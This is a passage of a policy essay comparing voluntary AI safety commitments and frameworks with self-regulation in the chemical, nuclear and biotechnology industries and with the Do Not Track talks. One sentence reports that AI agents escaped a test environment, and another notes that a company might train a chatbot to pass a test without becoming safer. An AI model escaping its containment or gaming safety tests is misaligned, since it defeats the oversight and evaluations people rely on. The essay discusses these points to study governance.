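The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the commitment to protect them, because Palantir, a data analysis company, scores zero in one part of the paper and 100% in another. Security is the weakest area by either average.

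The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is inflated because half of the companies don't make audio or image models and received the points anyway. The eight that do averaged about 84%, still the highest of any commitment.

Vague wording made other scores hard to interpret. The companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that involved. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment, and they question whether such broad commitments are meaningful.

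The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet their commitments, so belonging to a standing group may have helped. But the members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to do safety work and write about it, and four of them founded the Forum the same month they signed the commitments. The companies that joined could easily have been more committed already.

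### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Each framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The law firm Freshfields explains that they agreed to release the thresholds before the French summit in early 2025.

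Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025. More than half of all frameworks at that point had been published that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline may well have prompted some of them. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes two borderline cases: IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts all eight as having broken their promise.

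A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the researchers call them aspirational. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%. Those answers are already public, so companies probably don't lack the information to copy them.

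Many of the frameworks leave the most important decisions to the company. Most describe a pause in development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 don't mention internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

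Some companies also weakened their promises. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The version it published in August dropped this commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set one threshold at roughly doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI research, while the next version refers only to "substantially accelerating" it. The new version also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models.

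Anthropic and Meta had similar clauses about competitors. Such clauses make sense in an assurance game, where each company wants to comply only if its rivals do. They also mean that if one company weakens its commitments, others can weaken theirs.

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which grades nine companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks, and is meant to put reputational pressure on them. Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 out of 4, while OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Three companies failed: Mistral and xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek, which had not.

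The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). These changes are hard to reconcile with the promise all four made at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. Anthropic did at least explain its reasons publicly and at length when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

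The institute has strong views. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the release announcing the index that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Seven outside researchers and governance experts assigned the grades, but the institute chose the areas they graded.

### What public documents leave out

All of these assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, which can make a company look worse or better than it is. A zero from Wang and colleagues means that they found no adequate evidence, not that the company did nothing. This limitation matters most for the security of model weights, because describing defences in detail might help a thief. Some companies probably also scored lower in the 2026 index because they didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.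 Mistral also objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

The opposite error is to credit a company for a promise it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although its framework promised to share such results. They also checked whether a framework describes a process without judging how good the process is, so a company could get a high score for setting a threshold that is too high to catch anything.

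Different scoring methods can also reverse a ranking. Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21% to 20% in Stelling and colleagues' scores because its framework was more explicit about how its models could lead to catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' conduct outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

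None of these scores measures what the commitments changed. All 16 White House signatories report what their models can do, but they would do so anyway because it helps sell the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, though the company itself decides what counts as a match.

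### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have better evidence on the American chemical industry, because a law required companies to report their pollution. The industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% in the 1980s.

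All members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices didn't set targets. For example, one code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could achieve by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

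In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the federal government's Toxic Release Inventory, which covers releases of toxic chemicals from individual factories. Their data included 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of these companies took part in Responsible Care, and the others served as the comparison group.

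Members were larger on average than non-members and made different products, so comparing total pollution would have been unfair. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release in a given year. They measured how far each factory was above or below that level. If paint factories with 200 workers normally release 100 units and one releases 130, it is dirtier than its peers. A company improves in relative terms if its factories' releases fall compared with those of similar factories from one year to the next.

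Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but members cleaned up no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up.

The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method can only detect an effect from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study measured only toxic releases, so members may still have had fewer accidents or handled chemicals more safely in transport.

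King and Lenox think some companies joined the programme for protection. Membership made careless companies look careful, and after an accident they could cite the programme as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. A chatbot company facing a lawsuit would have the same reason to endorse a guideline that nobody checks.

The chemical industry later tightened the programme. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it now had a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing described compulsory compliance and auditing as remarkable for a programme that had begun defensively. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped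 the programme achieve its promise. King also concludes that the more successful self-regulation programmes often use third parties to check compliance. These accounts show that the rules became stricter, but they don't measure whether members' pollution then fell faster than non-members'.

### Inspections in nuclear power

American nuclear power companies had stricter self-regulation early on. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, regularly visit each plant and grade how well it is run. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor grade embarrasses them in front of people they know. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

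A government regulator backs up INPO. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO didn't need the power to punish members itself, because they all knew it could report them to the Commission.

Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that it had an easier job than Responsible Care because it had fewer members and government regulation reduced the competition between them. AI resembles nuclear power in having few leading companies, but they compete about as hard as chemical companies do, or harder. A frontier developer would be much less willing than a power company to let a rival's engineers inspect its systems.

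In their Oxford study, Simpson and colleagues are more optimistic about applying this experience to AI. They use incident statistics, regulatory documents and case histories to draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argue that voluntary initiatives can reduce AI risks without burdening companies too much. Even so, they address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators. Both industries had powerful regulators as well as consortia, so it is hard to say how much the consortia would have improved safety on their own.

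### What AI workshops lack

The table compares the two industrial programmes with an AI workshop that publishes an unsigned report.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting membership | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who checks conduct | Each company checks itself | Inspection teams with staff from other plants | Nobody |
| Cost of poor conduct | Informal pressure; expulsion possible but unused | Embarrassment, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Possible bad press |
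| Regulator that can act on the results | None for the codes themselves | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Usually none |

Some AI bodies have part of what is missing. Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum have lasting members, and the White House Accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors, although it is voluntary too. None of them has INPO's combination of regular inspection and a regulator that can close a plant.

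Researchers studying AI workshops also lack the kind of data that exposed Responsible Care. King and Lenox admit that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to disclose so much. Chatbot companies don't have to publish the data researchers would need to check whether products from companies that follow a guideline fail suicidal users less often than products from companies that don't.

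Chatbots are easier to check than nuclear plants because anyone with an account can test them. A convener could publish a test with its guideline and pay an independent group to run it twice a year on every major chatbot, including those whose makers didn't take part. Companies wouldn't have to sign anything or police their rivals. The testers couldn't see real users' conversations, and they would have to keep changing the questions because a company might train its chatbot to pass the test without making it any safer. Still, a company that had praised the guideline and then failed the test would have to explain why.

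## The record in biology: recombinant DNA and DNA synthesis

Biologists have been writing voluntary safety rules for new technologies since the 1970s, long enough to see who followed them and what governments did with them. Two cases are especially useful for judging the AI workshops. In 1975, scientists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. In 2009, companies that sell made-to-order DNA agreed to check what they were selling and who was buying it.

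### The 1974 letter

By the early 1970s, scientists could put genes from one organism into bacteria, which would copy them. They mostly used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut, so microbiologists worried that altered bacteria could spread disease. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. He called off the experiment in early 1972 after colleagues objected.

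In June 1973, a participant at a scientific conference said that they could now "put together any DNAs we want to". The organisers gave the subject half an hour on the last morning, when many people had left. Those who stayed agreed to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, but only a slim majority wanted to publicise the request. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT for one day in April 1974.

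Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* that July. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

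Eleven scientists signed the letter, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had helped make the technique practical, so the signatories were giving up experiments that they or their close colleagues might have done. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". That is a strong claim, since the letter set up no way to check compliance.

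The scientists had some help maintaining the pause. Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments, and one company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a notice that customers must not use them for those experiments. The pause was also narrow, as Berg later stressed in the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*. And the promised meeting gave scientists a date when they could argue for ending the pause.

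### Who went to Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Peterson's slightly different figures include four lawyers.

Very few participants came from industry. According to Peterson, the companies that sent senior researchers were General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle. If each sent one person, they made up less than 3% of the meeting. The organisers had wanted some industry participants because industrial production would involve much larger quantities of altered bacteria. Nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA yet, so these companies had less business to protect than the chatbot companies do at today's workshops.

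The National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation funded the conference, including travel for many participants. This public funding kept corporate sponsors out, but both agencies also funded biological research and presumably wanted it to continue.

Berg chose most of the guests by circulating a list of about 150 scientists among the organisers and the chairs of three working groups. The Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative there. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the group, but he couldn't come. They turned down the junior colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists. Berg and Baltimore believed they had also invited Jonathan King of MIT, another biologist who spoke out on social issues, but King said they hadn't.

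The organisers were more open with the press than most conveners of AI workshops. Journalists could attend if they stayed for the whole meeting and filed no stories until it ended. The organisers also recorded the sessions, but they promised participants that only archivists would keep the tapes, and they recommended a ban on copying them.

The organisers kept two large subjects off the agenda: biological warfare, and whether anyone should do this research at all. One of them, David Baltimore, reminded participants of these limits in his opening remarks. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that many people at the time thought a recent treaty had largely settled the question of biological weapons. The programme did include a session on law and ethics, but the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained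 the same year that the conference hadn't explicitly considered the broader social consequences of genetic engineering, according to the campaign outlet Inf'OGM (2025).

### Matching precautions to risk

Participants began with little hope of agreeing. Some didn't want to call any experiment hazardous, because they feared that the pause would become a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would impose a ban if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting stricter precautions for riskier ones. Participants could then argue about how risky an experiment was, and a scientist could accept tight limits on one type of experiment without accepting them on all types.

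*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, or measures to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
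| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could create a serious danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

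Sydney Brenner, a British biologist on the organising committee, proposed the weakened bacteria, which would be bred to die outside the laboratory so that an escape would do little harm. The statement allowed scientists to relax some physical precautions if they could show that their bacteria were safer. Researchers who wanted to do more ambitious experiments in ordinary laboratories therefore had a reason to work on safety.

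Some experiments were too dangerous for any containment level, so scientists were to postpone work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with large volumes of potentially harmful organisms. The statement calls all these classifications provisional and recommends annual meetings to reconsider them.

The containment guidance for recombinant DNA was much more specific than most of the texts AI workshops have produced. For example, a visitor to a laboratory could see whether it had an airlock. The 2017 Asilomar conference on AI met at the same site as the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA but mostly produced general principles.

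### How the participants agreed

The organisers could have written a summary on their own authority, since the Academy had asked them only for a report. They were wary of promising a vote because they didn't know how it would go. Brenner forced a decision by calling for votes.

At the end of the third day, the organisers drafted a provisional statement. In the final session, participants debated it section by section, proposed changes and voted by a show of hands. Berg and colleagues report "virtually unanimous" support for making containment part of every experiment, but they give no vote counts. Participants disagreed more sharply about how to assess particular risks. One member of the working group on animal viruses had already argued in a minority report that scientists needed more data before doing any of this work.

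The organisers then redrafted the text to reflect the votes and later written comments, and the Academy approved it in May. Participants therefore voted on the contents but not the final wording.

The scientists never reached the section on monitoring compliance. The organisers dropped it from the final statement for that reason and because it mostly suited American institutions, and attached a possible monitoring scheme to their own report instead. Like the companies and clinicians at Partnership on AI's suicide-prevention workshop, the scientists agreed on how people should behave without deciding who would check compliance.

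### From statement to federal guidelines

The NIH supplied the missing authority. It had already set up a committee, mostly of scientists, to turn the Asilomar recommendations into usable rules. In mid-1975, the committee adopted a draft that many scientists considered weaker than those recommendations. Berg and others who had been at Asilomar criticised it, and 48 biologists at another meeting signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the draft in December.

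In this episode, a specific public text let scientists who had attended the conference compare the draft with what they had agreed and object to the differences. A promise to act responsibly would have given them much less to compare.

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, also decided that the public had to have a say, which worried some scientists. He appointed a separate advisory committee that included students, ethicists and a judge, and invited groups such as Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club to its meetings. The closed conference led to a more open process before the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

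The NIH had no legal power to regulate laboratories in general. Its guidelines covered its own staff and the researchers it funded, and it relied on university committees to monitor them. But most academic biologists couldn't easily do without federal money, so the guidelines were hard to ignore. The arrangement also gave the NIH a conflict of interest, since it was promoting the research it was supposed to restrain.

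Private companies didn't receive these grants, so the guidelines didn't bind them. Joseph Califano, President Carter's health secretary, later instructed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines. That gave drug companies a strong reason to comply, but only if they needed the FDA's approval.

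### Cambridge and Congress

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had its own power over laboratories. In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory there for recombinant DNA work at the second-highest level of containment. Biologists at the university disagreed about its safety, and a local newspaper reported the dispute. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting Harvard, called hearings and asked why anyone would do such experiments in one of the country's most densely populated cities (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

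The council declared a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in the city and appointed a review board. Its members included physicians, clerical workers, neighbourhood leaders and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work under stricter conditions than the NIH required, and the city passed a law requiring additional containment and health monitoring.

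Unlike the NIH guidelines, Cambridge's law covered companies. In June 1982, a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge while the company was negotiating with the city over a larger plant. Biogen said the bacteria weren't dangerous, but its president still took water samples from nearby sewers and answered officials' questions.

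By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules on recombinant DNA. The area also has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry because companies and their lenders knew what a city would allow before they built there. Harvard and MIT may have done more than the rules to create the cluster, but the rules didn't drive the industry away.

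Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research nationally. None passed, partly because the members disagreed and partly because scientists lobbied to keep oversight with the NIH. Berg, one of the main organisers, later wrote that the scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as *Trust in Science* quotes him. He was admitting that the threat of regulation was a motive, whereas for most AI workshops it is only a likely one.

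### Success story or missed debate

Peterson finds broad agreement that the scientists were unusually far-sighted in pausing their own research while they considered its dangers. Later events seemed to support their flexible approach. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears were unlikely to come true, and the NIH gradually loosened its guidelines. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* also treats the early concerns as greatly overstated and credits the looser rules with helping to revolutionize medicine.

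If the experiments were never very dangerous, though, the lack of disasters is weak evidence that the precautions worked. The better evidence for the Asilomar approach is that scientists accepted burdensome limits when they didn't know the danger, then changed them as they learned more.

Critics focus on who defined the danger. Krimsky's history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) examined how scientists reduced a wide public controversy to a technical problem of laboratory hazards. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relationship between science and democracy, wrote a 2015 essay on gene editing with Krishanu Saha. They argued against treating Asilomar as a model, because its organisers had excluded questions that the public might have considered more important. Hurlbut has also criticised the idea that scientists should decide when a new technology needs public debate and that lawmakers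 should wait for them to do so.

The events in Cambridge support part of this criticism. Residents asked about sewers, crowded streets and a day-care centre near the laboratory's exhaust, none of which had been central at Asilomar. But the critics' preferred process might have taken longer, and the scientists were impatient to resume work. A short pause followed by provisional rules probably protected laboratory staff sooner than a full public debate would have, although it couldn't settle whether society wanted genetic engineering.

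### The 2025 anniversary meeting

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, organised the meeting with the Science History Institute, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The participants included artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous organisations, and the agenda covered AI and biological weapons.

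Despite the wider guest list, civil society groups and some scientists issued an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting. The headline of GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) summarized their view that scientists must not regulate themselves.

The meeting's participants spent three months drafting and revising 27 "entreaties" instead of issuing a joint statement. These were separate appeals on topics from biological weapons to the release of engineered organisms. Each needed the support of about 10% of participants, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* gives the minimum as 30 named authors or endorsers. Any 30 participants in 2025 could therefore publish an entreaty even if the other 270 disliked it, whereas a small minority could have blocked a principle at the 2017 AI conference, which required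 90% support.

A low threshold lets people make specific or unpopular proposals. One entreaty suggests a tiered system of access to biological data for AI, inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. The low threshold also means that a policymaker who reads an entreaty can't assume the participants as a whole supported it.

Another weakness, according to the Making Science Public blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), is that people who sign an entreaty only ask others to act, which leaves regulators nothing to turn into a rule. The post contrasts them with the scientists of 1975, whose promise to limit their own work could become an NIH rule.

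The contrast between promises and requests is real but slightly overstated. The clearest promise came in the 1974 letter, whose signatories gave up certain experiments themselves. The 1975 statement mostly urges scientists to use its recommendations until national bodies write their own codes. The NIH needed a detailed scheme and broad support among the researchers it funded. It could also turn a detailed request into a rule, but it would first have to find out whether researchers supported it.

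### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA raised the question of deliberate misuse, which the 1975 scientists had left out. Companies make DNA sequences to order and ship them to laboratories, so a supplier is well placed to notice a dangerous order. But checking costs money, and a customer who dislikes the delay can switch to another supplier.

In 2009, several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen both orders and customers. Suppliers had disagreed over how strict screening should be. A mainly German association of smaller companies had written a code that required a human expert to examine suspicious matches, while two large suppliers had promoted a cheaper, automated check against a fixed list. Those two then joined the consortium, whose protocol included human review. In 2010, the US government issued voluntary guidance that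 also recommended screening orders and customers.

The federal government later used research funding to make screening harder to avoid. A 2024 framework asked suppliers to attest that they met its requirements. The White House replaced it on 5 November 2026, and the new policy will apply in full from October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test their screening systems.

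A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's whole university, which gives administrators a reason to supervise purchases.

The policy doesn't cover private buyers. A supplier that sells to both universities and companies may find it easiest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers can avoid the cost of screening. Gaps remain in company screening, and according to the policy's preamble, responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

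Major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. Congress has two bipartisan bills before it, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, but neither had become law by mid-November. Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

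Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also sees a risk of regulatory capture in this process. The companies that already screen have the most relevant experience, but they would also benefit from rules that are expensive for their competitors. She notes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to sell to American customers.

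The protein designers who signed the 2024 commitments also voluntarily promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. Losing enough of these customers would give a supplier a reason to start screening even without a law, but the promise doesn't bind buyers who want to avoid screening.

### What carries over to AI companies

Both norms became stronger when funders made compliance a condition of funding. This is hard to repeat with frontier AI developers, which get most of their money from customers and investors. Purchasing rules can cover some of those customers, but not teenagers who use free companion apps.

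Califano's use of the FDA suggests another route. A regulator that already approves a type of product can make a voluntary guideline part of its approval. This might work for a chatbot sold as a medical treatment, but probably not for one sold as a friend, even if people use both in the same way.

When the NIH issued its guidelines, it could reach most of the people doing recombinant DNA research. But commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of recombinant DNA use, according to Scheffler, and the NIH's funding rules didn't apply to the companies doing it. AI guidelines could lose coverage the same way. For example, Partnership on AI's focus on the largest chatbots won't help much if people move to companion apps that other companies build on the same models.

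The 1974 pause is the hardest part of this record for AI developers to copy. Berg and his colleagues risked losing scientific credit to anyone who continued the experiments, but they weren't giving up sales. They agreed to wait only until experts had assessed the risks, and the conference was seven months away. A frontier developer that stops training could lose revenue and investors, with no clear date for starting again. Competing companies that agree to stop also risk an antitrust claim, as the September 2026 class action shows, whereas academic biologists had little reason to worry about one.

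Matching precautions to risk carries over better to AI. Frontier developers' safety frameworks similarly require stronger safeguards for more capable models. But the biologists could require an airlock before an experiment began and test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the lab. Companies have less reliable ways to contain software. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, and anyone can alter a model once its developer has released it for download. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left out data on viruses that infect humans. Rice University reports that a user put such data back within a month. Containment is even less relevant to a companion chatbot, since the harm may come from its intended use.

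DNA synthesis is the closer comparison for a chatbot workshop, because competing companies had to decide whether to pay for a safeguard that some customers didn't want. Many suppliers agreed to screen orders before any law required it, so competitors can agree on a voluntary norm. But 17 years later, suppliers that screen still compete with others that don't, and some of those that screen want Congress to require it. A limit on how long teenagers can chat would create the same problem, and probably a worse one, since a teenager can change apps faster than a laboratory can change suppliers.

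NIST's planned testing would be easier to copy than the funding rules. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for themselves, much as AI companies do when they report on their own commitments. If NIST tests suppliers' systems as planned, buyers will no longer have to rely on suppliers' own claims. Chatbot users would likewise not have to rely on AI companies' claims if a convener or a public body paid for independent tests.

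## The record online: privacy and free expression

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who had few products to protect, internet companies had large businesses at stake when they negotiated voluntary rules with privacy and human rights groups. Their record is therefore probably a better guide to what AI companies will do. Three of these negotiations dealt with one topic each: web tracking, facial recognition and governments' demands on the companies. Only the talks about government demands led to an arrangement that still operates.

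### Do Not Track

When someone opens a web page, her browser may contact companies she has never heard of, such as the advertising network that supplies a banner. A network with banners on thousands of sites can piece together much of what she reads and buys. Do Not Track was meant to let her object to tracking by all such companies at once.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, started a working group on the idea in 2011. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* lists more than 70 former participants. They came from browser makers such as Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, advertising associations, telecoms companies, universities, and rights groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

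W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* made the group's proceedings public and directed the group to seek consumer, advertising and regulatory perspectives. The group aimed for consensus, but if someone dissented, the chair could record the decision and the objections and move on. A small minority therefore could not block a decision, as it could under a 90% approval threshold. Effective participation took about one working day a week, which an advertising association can spare more easily than a small charity can.

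The Do Not Track signal is a short line that a browser adds to each request it sends to a website. The line contains "1" if the user prefers not to be tracked and "0" if she allows it. If she hasn't chosen, the browser leaves the line out. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines tracking as collecting data on a person's activity across different contexts, or using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. The specification lets a site report how it treats the signal but doesn't require it to stop tracking.

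The group put those duties in a companion text. "Do not track" could mean that companies shouldn't record a person's visits, or only that they shouldn't use the records to choose her advertisements. The answer in Doty, West and colleagues (2019), in *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, depends on who receives the signal. Suppose a woman who has switched it on reads an article about depression on a newspaper's website:

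- The newspaper may record the visit and use it to recommend other articles, because she chose to go there.
- The advertising network on the page must not connect the visit to what she does on other sites, unless she has consented or the network has permanently removed anything that could identify her.
- The network may still collect data to limit how often she sees an advertisement, bill the advertiser, catch fraud and fix errors.

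Both sides had reasons to dislike this. The network would lose much of what makes its data valuable, while companies could keep profiling visitors on their own popular sites. Privacy advocates would have to trust the network to use the data it still collected only for the permitted purposes.

The dispute over default settings was harder to resolve. Many people never change their browser settings, so the default would largely determine how many sent the signal. Fielding and Singer require browsers to leave the signal unset by default. They argue that websites would have no reason to treat an automatic signal as the user's choice, because it doesn't show what she wants. A privacy advocate could answer that leaving the setting unchanged doesn't show that a user wants companies to track her.

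In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn the signal on by default in its next browser. SuikaWiki, a Japanese wiki, links to a news report that an American advertising association was concerned, and to a change in the Apache web server software titled "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards". The companion text covers only browsers that meet the rules on user choice, so a site could ignore a browser that sent the signal by default and still claim to comply. Advertisers therefore had to honour the signal only under conditions that would probably keep it rare.

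By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Sending it added only eight bytes to a request, but websites and advertising networks had the harder task of honoring it, and few did. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, and Jia (2019) explained in the announcement that "adoption has not proceeded".

People close to the group disagreed about whom to blame. A proposed closing note said that too few W3C members were willing to implement the standard. Seltzer, W3C's contact for the group, suggested pointing to websites instead. The published version spreads responsibility across browsers, third parties and "the ecosystem at large". Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* accuses advertisers and publishers of refusing to respect the signal, and browser makers of doing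 little to build tools for recording consent. Baycloud had helped write the specification, so it isn't neutral.

### The facial recognition talks

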